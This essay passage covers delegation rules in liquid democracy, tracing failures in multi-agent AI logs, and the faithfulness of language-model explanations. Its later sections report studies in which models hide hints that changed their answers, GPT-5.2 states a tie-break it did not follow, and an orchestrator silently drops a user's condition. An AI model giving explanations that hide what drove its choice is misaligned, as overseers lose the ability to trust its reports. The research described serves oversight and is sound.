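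Brill and colleagues give two reasons for wanting confluence. It fits the idea that a delegate decides what happens to the votes they receive. It also spares delegates from keeping track of several casting voters and evaluating all of them before the next vote.

### One loop under three rules

Brubach and colleagues compare the rules on an example with six people. We can apply it to the cooperative by adding a sixth member, Fay. Ada's first choice is Bo, Bo's is Dora, and Dora's is Ada, so their first choices form a loop. Ada's backup is Emil, Bo's is Cem, and Dora's is Fay, and all three backups vote directly.

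| | LiquidFeedback | Depth-first | Breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's vote | not cast | Ada–Bo–Dora–Fay | Ada–Emil |
| Bo's vote | not cast | Bo–Dora–Ada–Emil | Bo–Cem |
| Dora's vote | not cast | Dora–Ada–Bo–Cem | Dora–Fay |
| Votes cast by each of Cem, Emil and Fay | 1 | 2 | 2 |

LiquidFeedback accepts only one delegate per person, so the members cannot enter their backups, and the loop's votes are lost unless one of the three people in it votes directly. Once the software has discarded such loops, everyone who still delegates has exactly one delegate, so a single path can explain where each person's vote went.

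Depth-first delegation sends Ada's vote to Bo, her first choice, and then to Dora, Bo's first choice. Dora's first choice is Ada, but a path may not visit anyone twice, so the vote goes to Dora's backup, Fay. Bo's and Dora's votes follow the same loop but leave it at different points.

Ada ends up holding three votes. Her own and Dora's go to Bo, while Bo's, which reached her through Dora, goes to Emil. The Golden Rule still holds, since Ada can see that her own vote went through Bo and Dora to Fay. But the votes she held took different paths from her, and the same is true of the votes Bo and Dora held.

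Google Votes probably worked like this. The program listed every possible path for every person, which can take exponential time, and then picked each person's highest-ranked delegate who had a path to a casting voter. The published description omits how it chose among several paths through that delegate. Brubach and colleagues think depth-first is the most likely reading. It may instead have taken the shortest of these paths, which would give Ada–Bo–Cem, Bo–Dora–Fay and Dora–Ada–Emil. Ada would then send her own vote to Bo and Dora's vote to Emil, so single-path explanations would fail here as well.

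Kotsialou and Riley (2018) introduced breadth-first delegation in *Incentivising Participation in Liquid Democracy with Breadth-First Delegation*. Google's engineers had called their own method a kind of breadth-first search, but Kotsialou and Riley found that an example in a Google talk gave a different result from breadth-first delegation. In the six-person example, breadth-first delegation sends each vote in the loop straight to its owner's backup, and everyone has one outgoing arrow but nobody gets their first choice.

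Depth-first and breadth-first delegation both give every casting voter two votes here, so the cooperative gets the same outcome from either rule. Only the explanations differ, with Ada holding Fay accountable for her vote under one rule and Emil under the other.

### Why top choices and single paths conflict

Brubach and colleagues prove that the trouble with Google Votes does not depend on how one fills the gap in its description. Their theorem concerns any rule that meets three conditions:

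1. It sends each person's own vote to their highest-ranked delegate through whom a path to a casting voter exists.
2. It never lets a vote visit the same person twice.
3. It guarantees that the vote reaches a casting voter.

No such rule can give single-path explanations for every preference graph.

The six-person example proves this. Ada's first choice, Bo, is workable because a path runs from Ada through Bo to Cem, so the first condition requires Ada's own vote to go to Bo. For the same reason, Bo's own vote must go to Dora and Dora's to Ada. If the rule could give single-path explanations, every vote that reached Ada would also go to Bo, every vote that reached Bo would go to Dora, and every vote that reached Dora would go to Ada. The three votes would then circle forever, which the second and third conditions forbid. So at least one of the three must send their own vote to their first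 choice and a vote they received to their backup, which means that person's votes take two paths.

Dropping the second condition would not help. If votes always left Ada by the same arrow, they would still circle forever, no matter how many times they could visit her.

The conflict can arise only if the preference graph contains a loop. Without loops, Ada's best workable delegate is the same for every vote she holds, wherever it came from. This is true for everyone, so each person can send all their votes to their own best workable delegate, and every vote reaches a casting voter. The theorem therefore does not show how often a real group would run into the problem.

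The other rules avoid the impossibility result in different ways. LiquidFeedback has no ranked lists, so voters cannot submit the rankings in the example. Breadth-first does not meet the first condition. That is enough, because a vote that reaches Bo then always follows the same route as Bo's own vote. Suppose Ada's vote went through Bo and then took a different route. Breadth-first chose Bo's route because it was shorter, or equally short and better ranked, so Ada's vote should have taken it too, unless it had already visited someone on that route. But then her vote could have gone from that person to the casting voter without passing through Bo, which would have been shorter still.

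Kotsialou and Riley use this argument to show that Ada's vote and Bo's end with the same casting voter. Brill and colleagues prove the stronger result that the votes share the whole path from Bo onwards. They also show that a rule that compares paths only by the ranks along them is confluent exactly when it meets two requirements. Adding the same first step to two paths must not change which is better, and adding a detour in front of a path must never improve it. Depth-first fails the second requirement because it prefers a first choice followed by a second choice, with ranks (1, 2), to a direct second choice, with rank (2).

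Kotsialou and Riley rejected depth-first delegation for a different reason. Under it, a voter can be worse off for receiving someone else's vote. A small change to the example shows how. Suppose Fay is absent and Dora's backup is Emil. Cem votes for the release and Emil votes against it. If Dora abstains, depth-first sends Ada's and Bo's votes to Cem, and the release wins by three to one. If Dora delegates instead, her own vote also goes to Cem, but her participation opens a new route around the loop for Ada's and Bo's votes. Those votes now go to Emil, and the release Cem supports loses by three to two.

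Breadth-first delegation never harms a casting voter in this way, as long as the voting method never leaves people worse off for voting. Brubach and colleagues give this advantage little weight when choosing a rule, because Cem still has reason to vote and could not help himself by refusing Dora's vote.

### What a single path costs

Breadth-first delegation prioritizes short paths over the voter's ranking, so it can send a vote to the voter's last choice. Brill and colleagues used simulations to measure how much this matters, since they knew of no real data on ranked delegations. They started from friendship networks, picked a random fifth of the people as casting voters, and had everyone else rank their friends at random, favoring those with whom they had many friends in common.

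They also tested *BordaBranching*, which gives each person one outgoing arrow and makes the sum of all the ranks as small as possible, and *MinSum*, which picks for each person the path with the smallest sum of ranks. Both are confluent. These are the averages over 1,000 artificial networks of 1,000 people:

| Rule | Average path length | Longest path | Average rank | Worst rank | Largest share of votes |
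|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | 1.4 | 3.4 | 2.22 | 10.0 | 2% |
| MinSum | 1.9 | 5.5 | 1.46 | 4.8 | 2% |
| BordaBranching | 4.5 | 19.3 | 1.08 | 2.7 | 8% |
| Depth-first | 5.0 | 22.9 | – | 3.0 | 7% |

Path length is the number of arrows in a path, and the last column shows the share held by the most powerful casting voter. The average rank is taken over the arrows that people's votes leave by. Depth-first has no entry there because one person's votes may leave by several arrows.

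BordaBranching gives single-path explanations and still gave most people their first-choice delegate. Its average rank of 1.08 means that at most 8% of the people who delegated got anyone else, and some of those people's first choices would not have led to a cast vote under any rule. Depth-first did slightly worse than BordaBranching on path length and worst rank, so the cooperative would gain little by giving up single-path explanations to use it.

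The larger trade-off is between giving votes to people's top choices and keeping paths short. On part of the real Facebook network, with 63,731 people, the longest breadth-first path averaged 5.6 arrows, but somebody's vote typically went to their 42nd choice. With BordaBranching, the worst rank averaged 5.7, but the longest path had 33 arrows. Such a path still counts as a single-path explanation, but the person at its start may know only the next person on it. MinSum looks like a reasonable compromise, with a longest path of 8.2 arrows and a worst rank of 7.

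All these rankings came from a formula. In a real group, people might name only two or three delegates they trust. No vote could then go to anyone's 42nd choice, but more votes would get stuck in loops.

In the six-person example, BordaBranching also lets a tie-break decide who controls the outcome, a weakness that the averages do not show. Two of the three people in the loop keep their first choice and the third uses a backup. If Dora uses her backup, all three votes in the loop go to Fay, who then casts four of the six votes. If Ada or Bo does, Emil or Cem casts the four. The sum of the ranks is the same in all three cases, so the options tie.

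### Instructions passed between AI agents

The cooperative's assistant may not do all its work itself. It might give testing to one sub-agent, the release notes to a second and publishing to a third. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, describe this common arrangement. A supervisor splits a task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and combines what they return into one result. (They call the supervisor the "principal", as economists would. "Orchestrator" avoids confusion with the people whose instructions it takes.)

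The theorem on single paths does not apply to most such systems, because it concerns whole votes that travel along ranked lists, and part of an orchestrator's job is to split tasks. If Emil writes "fix the data bug and warn the customers", two sub-agents should each get one part, and he would have no reason to want a single path.

Some systems could meet the theorem's conditions, though. Suppose a company has three support agents, for billing, databases and security. Each forwards the cases it cannot handle to the next agent in a loop, and each has a human colleague as its backup. The software never returns a case to an agent that has already seen it, and every case must reach a human. If each agent must also send the cases that start with it to its first choice whenever possible, the proof applies step by step, and at least one agent will send some forwarded cases to a different recipient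 than its own cases. This is an inference from the theorem's premises, and none of the voting papers discusses such a system.

The consequences are milder for software than for a political party. A program can number every instruction and log each transfer, so each principal can see the path of their own instruction. An engineer can also list everything that passed through the database agent and where it went, and although that list may be long, a computer can search it.

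The agent itself may have no such overview. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents with different principals arrange meetings. In one scenario, a professor's agent had to agree a meeting time with the agents of up to seven teaching assistants. By default, it held each conversation in a separate session, so it replied to each assistant's agent without the other conversations in its context. When the professor's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the others on GPT-5.4, it succeeded in seven of ten runs with one assistant and in none with three, five or seven. Some runs continued without reaching agreement, and in others different assistants received different times for the same meeting.

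When the professor's agent kept all its conversations in one session, it succeeded in nine of ten runs with seven assistants. But in another scenario, where each student wanted a separate meeting, the shared session led the agent to send students updates about meetings that did not concern them. An agent with enough information to account for everything it received can also reveal one principal's business to another.

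If Dora asks the cooperative's assistant what it did with everyone's instructions, the answer may therefore come from a session that received only hers. Rauba and colleagues add that an agent typically constructs its explanation of a decision after the fact, and that a supervisor usually has access to neither its sub-agents' full context nor their reasoning. Basing the account on logs seems safer than asking the agents.

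Bo may pass Ada's vote to someone she dislikes, but it remains one vote, whereas AI agents usually rewrite the instructions they receive. Suppose Emil tells the assistant to hold the release until someone has fixed the bug that corrupts customer data. The assistant asks the testing sub-agent to check that all tests pass. No test covers the bug, so the sub-agent reports success and the release goes out. The log shows an unbroken path from Emil to the sub-agent, even though the assistant left out his condition when it instructed the sub-agent.

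In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) give a real example of such a loss. A group of agents had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that lie farthest apart. One agent ran a program that correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. Guo and colleagues conclude that knowing where information came from is different from knowing where it went wrong.

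### Finding the step that went wrong

Since 2025, researchers have measured how well AI models can find such errors in the logs of multi-agent systems. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the first benchmark, Who&When, with failure logs from 127 systems. Experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. The model being tested has to identify both from the log.

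*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic attribute a failure to the right agent and step. On short logs, which average nine steps, the models named the right agent in 57% to 67% of cases and the right step in 43% to 52%. On long logs, which average 29 steps, the ranges were 57% to 82% for the agent but only 25% to 39% for the step. Claude Opus 5 was best at finding the agent in long logs, and Opus 4.8 was best at finding the step. The long-log percentages are all multiples of 1/28, so the test apparently used 28 long logs, and small differences between models mean little.

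Naming the right agent often doesn't explain a failure. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the older GPT-4o named the right agent in 60% of long logs but the right step in only 7%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. Emil wants to know whether the assistant dropped his condition or the sub-agent ignored it. The step matters more to him than the agent, because if the assistant acted at ten points, its name alone does not tell him what to change.

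Some models' internal activations may contain information that is missing from their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven small open models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the right step in 48% of short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14%. But the classifier was trained on other labelled logs from the same benchmark, so it may have partly learned which kinds of step the experts tended to mark.

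Better logs also help. Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs with complete records, including every agent's inputs and the system's design. Its main method identified the agent at fault in 66% of cases and the step in 30%. Without the inputs and system information, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. The tests used older models, and the judge knew the correct answer to the task, which a principal often would not. But even a very good model cannot read an input that nobody recorded, so the cooperative should log what each sub-agent received as well as what it produced. Otherwise, Emil will have no way to see that his condition never arrived.

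Early errors were especially hard to trace. In Magentic-One, a system with a central orchestrator, the method found the decisive step in 52% of cases when that step came in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it came in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later. Most of Magentic-One's failures began early, often in the orchestrator's first decisions about planning and assigning the work. An orchestrator also first puts a principal's instruction into its own words at this stage.

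Guo and colleagues tested whether knowing how information travelled between steps helps to find the decisive error. A model called Jev estimated which earlier steps each step depended on and used these links in its search. Across four sets of logs, the links alone changed its accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.5 percentage points. Accuracy rose by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points when Jev also checked whether each agent had used its sources faithfully. These modest gains suggest that a principal needs each handover checked as well as listed. An exact log might have helped more, because Jev had to infer the links.

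The method's accuracy also depended on the kind of failure. It found the right step in 31% of the long Who&When logs and in 81% of the Magentic-One runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. The newer benchmark contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run (*ReCast*, 2026). This makes the right answer clear, but the inserted errors can be easy to spot. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a classifier that read each step in isolation found the faulty one in 95% to 100% of the runs from two of the benchmark's agent systems. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the benchmark's single-agent runs because models had nearly solved them. An assistant that gradually loses the meaning of Emil's instruction is probably closer to the natural failures, where scores remain low.

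Low scores may also reflect disagreement about the right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts agreed on only 16%, and just one expert marked 56%. The researchers argue that many failures have no single correct explanation. In one of their examples, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and blames the step where they did something else, while another thinks writing code first was fine and blames a later step.

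Chen and colleagues found considerably more agreement. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their experts scored 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the decisive step before discussing any cases. The experts had to choose one decisive step under fixed rules. For example, if a later agent had the job of catching a mistake and missed it, they had to blame that agent. By contrast, In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no such guidance. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to come from having no shared rule about who should have caught an error. The cooperative could write one before it gives its assistant any sub-agents.

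## Giving a reason for the choice between acceptable delegates

A complete record of where a vote went does not explain why. In the cooperative's original dispute, Ada accepts either Bo or Emil as her delegate. The assistant can show her that her vote went to Bo and then to Dora, who voted yes. Ada may still ask why the assistant chose Bo. Emil has even more reason to ask, because Ada's vote decided the release against him.

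Ada said she didn't mind which acceptable delegate she got, so any reason for choosing Bo has to come from the rule. If she had ranked Bo first, her ranking would be the reason.

### Arbitrary decisions

Brubach and colleagues call a decision *arbitrary* if the rule's stated aims and constraints allow several delegations, the rule picks one of them deterministically, and the choice affects the outcome. Let $\mathcal{D}(G)$ be the set of delegation graphs that the aims and constraints allow for a preference graph $G$, and let $w(d)$ be the side that wins under delegation graph $d$. A deterministic rule $f$ decides arbitrarily at $G$ if

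$$w(d) \neq w(f(G)) \quad \text{for some } d \in \mathcal{D}(G).$$

A fixed tie-break does not make a decision less arbitrary in this sense. Suppose the cooperative's program always picks the delegate whose name comes first in the alphabet. It gives the same answer every time, and anyone can check it, but alphabetical order is unrelated to the program's stated aim of respecting people's wishes about delegates.

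The theorem on arbitrary decisions shows that no deterministic rule that accepts unranked lists of delegates can always respect the right to delegate, give single-path explanations and avoid arbitrary decisions. The proof needs only three people. Suppose Ada accepts either Dora or Emil as her delegate, Dora votes yes and Emil votes no.

1. Ada has a path to a casting voter, so the right to delegate requires the rule to pass on her vote.
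2. Single-path explainability forbids splitting the vote, so all of it goes either to Dora or to Emil.
3. If it goes to Dora, yes wins by two to one. If it goes to Emil, no wins by two to one.
4. A deterministic rule always makes the same choice here. Whichever delegate it picks, the other was also allowed and would have reversed the outcome.

One could object that a rule's aims might favour one of the two delegates. For example, the cooperative could adopt the aim "when in doubt, keep the current version", which would send Ada's vote to Emil. His win would then follow from a stated aim, so it would not count as arbitrary.

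A slightly different argument, which is not in the paper, deals with this objection. It assumes that the rule ignores people's names and treats yes and no alike. Swapping Dora with Emil and yes with no leaves the preference graph unchanged, so the delegation graph must stay the same too. But the swap turns an arrow from Ada to Dora into one from Ada to Emil, so the rule can produce neither arrow. The cooperative's "when in doubt" aim avoids this result only because it treats yes and no differently.

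Both arguments show only that the conflict can occur, not that it is common. In the five-person dispute, keeping paths short is a reason to choose Emil. Spreading votes as evenly as possible gives no reason to choose either delegate, because the votes divide three to two either way. If one side is winning by a wide margin, Ada's single vote doesn't affect the outcome, so the choice isn't arbitrary under the definition.

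### Four ways out

The cooperative could require ranked lists. If Ada ranks Dora above Emil, her vote goes to Dora, and both Ada and Emil can see why. Depth-first and breadth-first delegation then never face a tie, because any two paths from Ada split at some person, and that person's ranking decides between them. Ranked lists aren't enough under every rule, though, since BordaBranching needed a tie-break in the six-person loop. Ada may also have no preference between Dora and Emil. If she ranks them at random, the choice is still arbitrary, though she now makes it herself.

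The theorem covers only deterministic rules, so a coin toss avoids it. Brubach and colleagues consider a lottery free of arbitrary decisions if the rule's aims allow only one set of odds. In the three-person case, equal treatment gives Dora and Emil a 50% chance each. In larger graphs the odds may be less obvious. Suppose Ada accepts Emil or Bo, and Bo accepts Dora or Fay. A rule that draws evenly among each person's delegates, as the random walk rule does, sends Ada's vote to Emil half the time. A rule that draws evenly among the three possible paths sends it to him a third of the time. Unless the cooperative's aims favour one of these methods, choosing between them is another arbitrary decision. Emil may also object to deciding a release by coin toss, even if he accepts that the coin was fair.

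The rule could instead split Ada's vote between Dora and Emil, but then a single path would no longer explain where her vote went. The result would be a tie at 1.5 to 1.5, the same margin as if Ada had not voted. Splitting has more effect when most of her delegates vote the same way. If she accepts three casting voters and two of them vote yes, the yes side gains a net third of a vote.

Finally, the rule could leave Ada's vote undelegated, which gives up the right to delegate. Dora's vote and Emil's then cancel out. Asking Ada to vote directly might settle the matter, but it would give her back the work she was trying to delegate. If ten people had delegated to Ada, trusting her to find a good delegate, they would all lose their votes too, because she found two acceptable delegates and had no preference between them.

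### Objectives that are hard to compute

A rule can have a clear aim and still leave room for arbitrary decisions if nobody can compute the best answer. Spreading votes as evenly as possible while giving everyone a single path is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Brubach and colleagues list three options for such a rule: computing the exact answer for small groups, using a rule of thumb, or using an approximation algorithm, which quickly finds a result guaranteed to be within a certain distance of the best one.

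Suppose that in the best possible assignment, the voter who casts the most votes casts 50, and the program guarantees at most twice that. Any assignment in which no voter casts more than 100 votes is then acceptable, and there may be many. Two programs with the same guarantee can return different assignments and different winners, so the choice of program is itself arbitrary.

If the organisers choose the program after the votes are in, they could run several and keep the one whose result they like. Choosing it beforehand prevents this, but does not give Emil a better reason for his loss. He can learn that the program found an acceptable assignment in which he lost, and perhaps that another acceptable assignment would have let him win. An exact method removes this problem for small groups, but several assignments may still tie for best, as in the three-person case.

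### Justifying an outcome from principles

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, offers another kind of reason. Cailloux and Endriss derived outcomes step by step from axioms, which are principles that most people would accept. Peters, Procaccia and colleagues build on this idea in *Explainable Voting* (2020). They point out that a trace of an algorithm lets voters check its work but is unlikely to convince them that the decision was good.

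Their main example is the Borda rule. With $m$ options, each voter gives $m-1$ points to their first choice, $m-2$ to their second and so on, down to 0 for the last. Suppose the cooperative must choose a release date. Ada and Bo both prefer Friday to Monday and Monday to next month, while Cem has the opposite ranking. Friday gets 4 points, Monday 3 and next month 2. An explanation from axioms doesn't mention points at all:

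1. If only Ada voted, Friday should win, because it is her first choice.
2. If only Bo and Cem voted, their opposite rankings would cancel out, and all three dates should tie.
3. If two separate groups have some winners in common, those should win when the groups vote together. The only date in both sets of winners is Friday.

Peters and colleagues prove that an explanation of this kind exists for every Borda outcome, and that its length grows at most with the square of the number of options. The reason is that a Borda score depends only on contests between pairs of options. If $\delta_{ab}$ is the number of voters who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the number who prefer $b$ to $a$, and $n$ is the number of voters, then

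$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{b \neq a} \delta_{ab} + \frac{n(m-1)}{2}.$$

For Friday, both margins are 1, so the score is 1 + 3 = 4. There are $m(m-1)/2$ such pairs. The proof rebuilds their margins, up to a common multiple, from a similar number of simple elections with obvious winners.

They also prove that, with these axioms, much shorter explanations are impossible for almost every large set of random ballots. An explanation that uses too few of the simple elections leaves another winner possible, because some other voting rule is consistent with every step but picks that winner.

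The number of voters hardly affects the length of an explanation. Peters and colleagues explain the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which had more than 3,000 voters, in barely more steps than an example with eight voters. But a food bank that uses the Borda rule to choose among 200 charities would have 19,900 pairs of charities to deal with. For plurality and approval voting, the length grows only in proportion to the number of options.

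Other kinds of explanation scale differently. *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* (2024) looks for the smallest set of facts about the ballots that guarantees the winner. For the Borda rule, this set can grow in proportion to the number of voters, though in simulations it tended to be smaller when the winner had a larger margin. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) gives fast algorithms for finding similar sets, and notes that explaining why each loser lost does not necessarily explain why the winner won.

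*Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving* (Boixel and Endriss, 2020) extended the approach so that it does not depend on a particular voting rule. A justification consists of general principles and an explanation that applies them to the actual ballots. The principles must come from a list that the audience accepts, and at least one voting rule must satisfy them all, since contradictory principles could justify any outcome. The explanation must show that the principles require the outcome, without any unnecessary steps.

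This last condition means that one set of principles can never justify two different outcomes for the same ballots. Some voting rule satisfies every principle in the set, and any valid explanation based on that set must match the single outcome the rule returns. Different sets can still support different outcomes, so someone who chooses the principles after seeing the ballots can sometimes choose the result.

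Boixel and Endriss used a program to try seven axioms on all 216 possible elections with three voters and three options. In 204 of them, one option beat each of the others head-to-head, and the program could justify it as the winner. In the other 12, each option was ranked first on one ballot, second on another and third on the last. The program could justify a three-way tie but no single winner, which they consider the right answer because nothing distinguishes the options.

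Ada's three-person case has the same kind of symmetry, although their method deals with rankings of options, not delegations. If the principles treat all people alike, and treat yes and no alike, they can support a tie but not the choice of Dora over Emil. The honest reason for choosing Dora is then that the rule had to pick someone.

At first, finding justifications took between 5 and 30 minutes, even for elections this small. Nardi, Boixel and Endriss later developed a method that they consider fast enough for decisions of practical interest (*A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*, 2022).

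An explanation can also contain arbitrary choices. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) gives each voter an imaginary budget and explains why a committee won by showing how the voters' payments supported the winners. Many sets of payments usually fit the same committee. The paper therefore requires voters in symmetric positions to have symmetric budgets and payments, so that a difference in the explanation reflects a real difference between voters.

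Explanations seem to affect how people feel about a result. In an experiment in *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction* (2022), automatically generated explanations reduced the share of participants who thought another candidate was more deserving. This is useful when the outcome is well justified, but it suggests that a fluent explanation, which language models are very good at writing, could also reconcile Emil to a choice made for no good reason.

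### What a question can and cannot settle

The theorem on arbitrary decisions applies to an AI aggregator that must work from unranked lists, choose deterministically, pass on every vote it can and keep each vote whole. An assistant that can ask Ada to choose between Bo and Emil may have more to work from than an unranked list.

Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, prove a result that shows what such a question adds. An AI system recommends investments to a wealth manager's client, who could be in either of two situations, $\theta$ or $\theta'$. The system receives the same input $I$ in both. If the sets of portfolios that would be best for the client in each situation, $X^*(\theta)$ and $X^*(\theta')$, have no portfolio in common, no rule that uses only $I$ can guarantee the best choice in both situations.

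The proof first considers a deterministic rule, which returns the same portfolio $f(I)$ in both situations. No portfolio is in both sets, so the rule fails in at least one situation. A randomised rule has the same odds in both situations, and any portfolio it might draw fails in at least one of them, so it can't be certain of succeeding in both. A more capable model doesn't help, because the input lacks the information it would need.

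In their worked example, an entrepreneur has €4 million to invest after selling a business and may owe a payment of €0.2 million or €1.8 million within a year. Each portfolio's score is the product of a rating for returns and a rating for liquidity:

| Portfolio | Available within a year | Score | Covers €0.2m | Covers €1.8m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €0.4m | 18 | yes | no |
| B | €1.2m | 36 | yes | no |
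| C | €2.0m | 27 | yes | yes |

B is best if the payment is small, and only C works if it is large. A cautious system could choose C without asking, but it would lose 9 points whenever the payment was small. If both amounts were equally likely, learning the amount would gain 4.5 points on average, minus whatever is lost by asking.

Paying that cost does not always lead to a better decision. In simulations with four invented clients under eight conditions each, Kurz and colleagues gave the AI system its instructions in three forms. It reached the correct decision in all 32 cases with every form, but asked 20 questions with each of two forms and 26 with the third. At the simulated prices, the six extra questions cost the clients €450 and the managers €672.

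If the client refuses to answer, the system needs a policy for what to do next. Kurz and colleagues compare two policies for Swiss financial services. One requires the system to know the size of the payment before it makes any recommendation. The other lets the system propose C to a human reviewer without knowing the size.

The proposition applies to the cooperative's assistant without much change. Two different people could have written Ada's message that she doesn't mind whether Bo or Emil decides. If she thought about this particular release, one would prefer Bo because he understands the customers' deadlines, and the other would prefer Emil because she worries about the database. The assistant cannot be sure of serving both well based on the message alone, but it could tell them apart by asking a question.

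Suppose instead that Ada really doesn't mind, so both choices are equally good for her. The proposition then does not apply, but the theorem on arbitrary decisions still applies, because the choice matters to Dora and Emil. Asking Ada can't reveal a preference, because she has none, but it does make her the one who picks. That may still be an improvement, because the vote is hers and Emil can ask her for her reason. However, the wording of the question can influence her, especially if the assistant mentions that her answer will decide the release.

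If she doesn't reply before the deadline, holding the decision back, as Kurz and colleagues' system does, would favour Emil. The cooperative could instead agree in advance that silence counts as abstention, or that the assistant tosses a coin. Each rule gives up one of the theorem's conditions, but members would know beforehand which one.

The assistant may also have information that a preference graph leaves out, such as who wrote the database code. It could then choose Emil because he wrote that code and the release affects the database. If the cooperative has told it to favour expertise, this is a proper reason, and the choice isn't arbitrary under the definition. Otherwise, the assistant has decided the vote using an aim of its own.

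If the assistant's answers vary between runs, the probability of each answer depends on the model's training and the wording of the prompt. The rule's aims don't determine these probabilities, so Brubach and colleagues' exception for lotteries does not apply.

### Stated reasons that did not drive the choice

When a short program routes a vote, the rule it applies is the reason for the result, but a language model's explanation may include a reason that played no part in its choice. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reports what influenced the decision.

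*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by adding one fact to the prompt and checking whether the decision changes. The explanation should mention the fact if, and only if, the fact changed the decision. For the cooperative, the added fact could be that Emil is the lead engineer. If the assistant switches from Bo to Emil and then writes only about the customers' deadlines, its explanation is unfaithful. Citing Emil's title would be just as unfaithful if the choice had been the same without it. The paper also trains models with this test, rewarding them when they mention a fact that changed the decision or leave out one that didn't.

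Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a one-sided version of the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. He gave them 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. The hint was a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had given that answer before, or an entry from a leaked answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Young checked whether their reasoning in those cases acknowledged the hint.

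The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the leaked answer key in 79% of cases, the professor in 54% and their own supposed earlier answer in 36%. This pattern is awkward for an assistant with several principals, because when Emil writes "we already agreed to wait", his message resembles the kind of hint that the models acknowledged least often.

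The rates depend heavily on how responses are judged. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge, Young found that Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged hints in 68% of cases, while a combination of keyword rules and other AI judges gave 99%, the highest rate of any model. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 75%, while an earlier study with less explicit hints reported 39%.

Young also searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for keywords. The chain of thought mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but many may have replied briefly because the prompts asked them only to select an answer. Either way, a principal who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

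Explanations can also be unfaithful without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. The correct answer is "yes" to exactly one question in each pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered "no" to both questions about a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly from the hemispheres in one response, but in another, where that reasoning would have led to "yes", it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

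Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two and the errors matched a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on that topic. GPT-4o mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, compared with 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. The pattern suggests a model sometimes settles on an answer first and finds an argument afterwards, but the researchers acknowledge that reversing a question may also change which facts the model recalls.

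Explanations can still be useful when they are imperfect. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's explanation helps others to predict what it will do in a similar case. Eighteen models answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

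$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the score is 10/30, or 33%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped 1.7 to 4.3 points more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. So a model's explanations seem to contain some information about how it decides.

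However, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. One example is much like a choice between two equally acceptable delegates. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the men died again. The neutral tie-break it had stated did not describe what it did. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

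Each model answered each question only once, so chance may explain some of these reversals. Repeated runs of Qwen3-32B showed that randomness would limit even a perfect predictor to a score of 78%. The model scored 36%, so most of the shortfall had other causes. The average score was only 6% on the moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on diabetes cases. Choosing between Dora and Emil is probably closer to the dilemmas, because it has no correct answer for the model to reason towards.

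*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reports that asking a model to explain itself can change its decision, as can small changes of wording irrelevant to the question. A single reversal in any such test is therefore weak evidence, and researchers should repeat each version many times.

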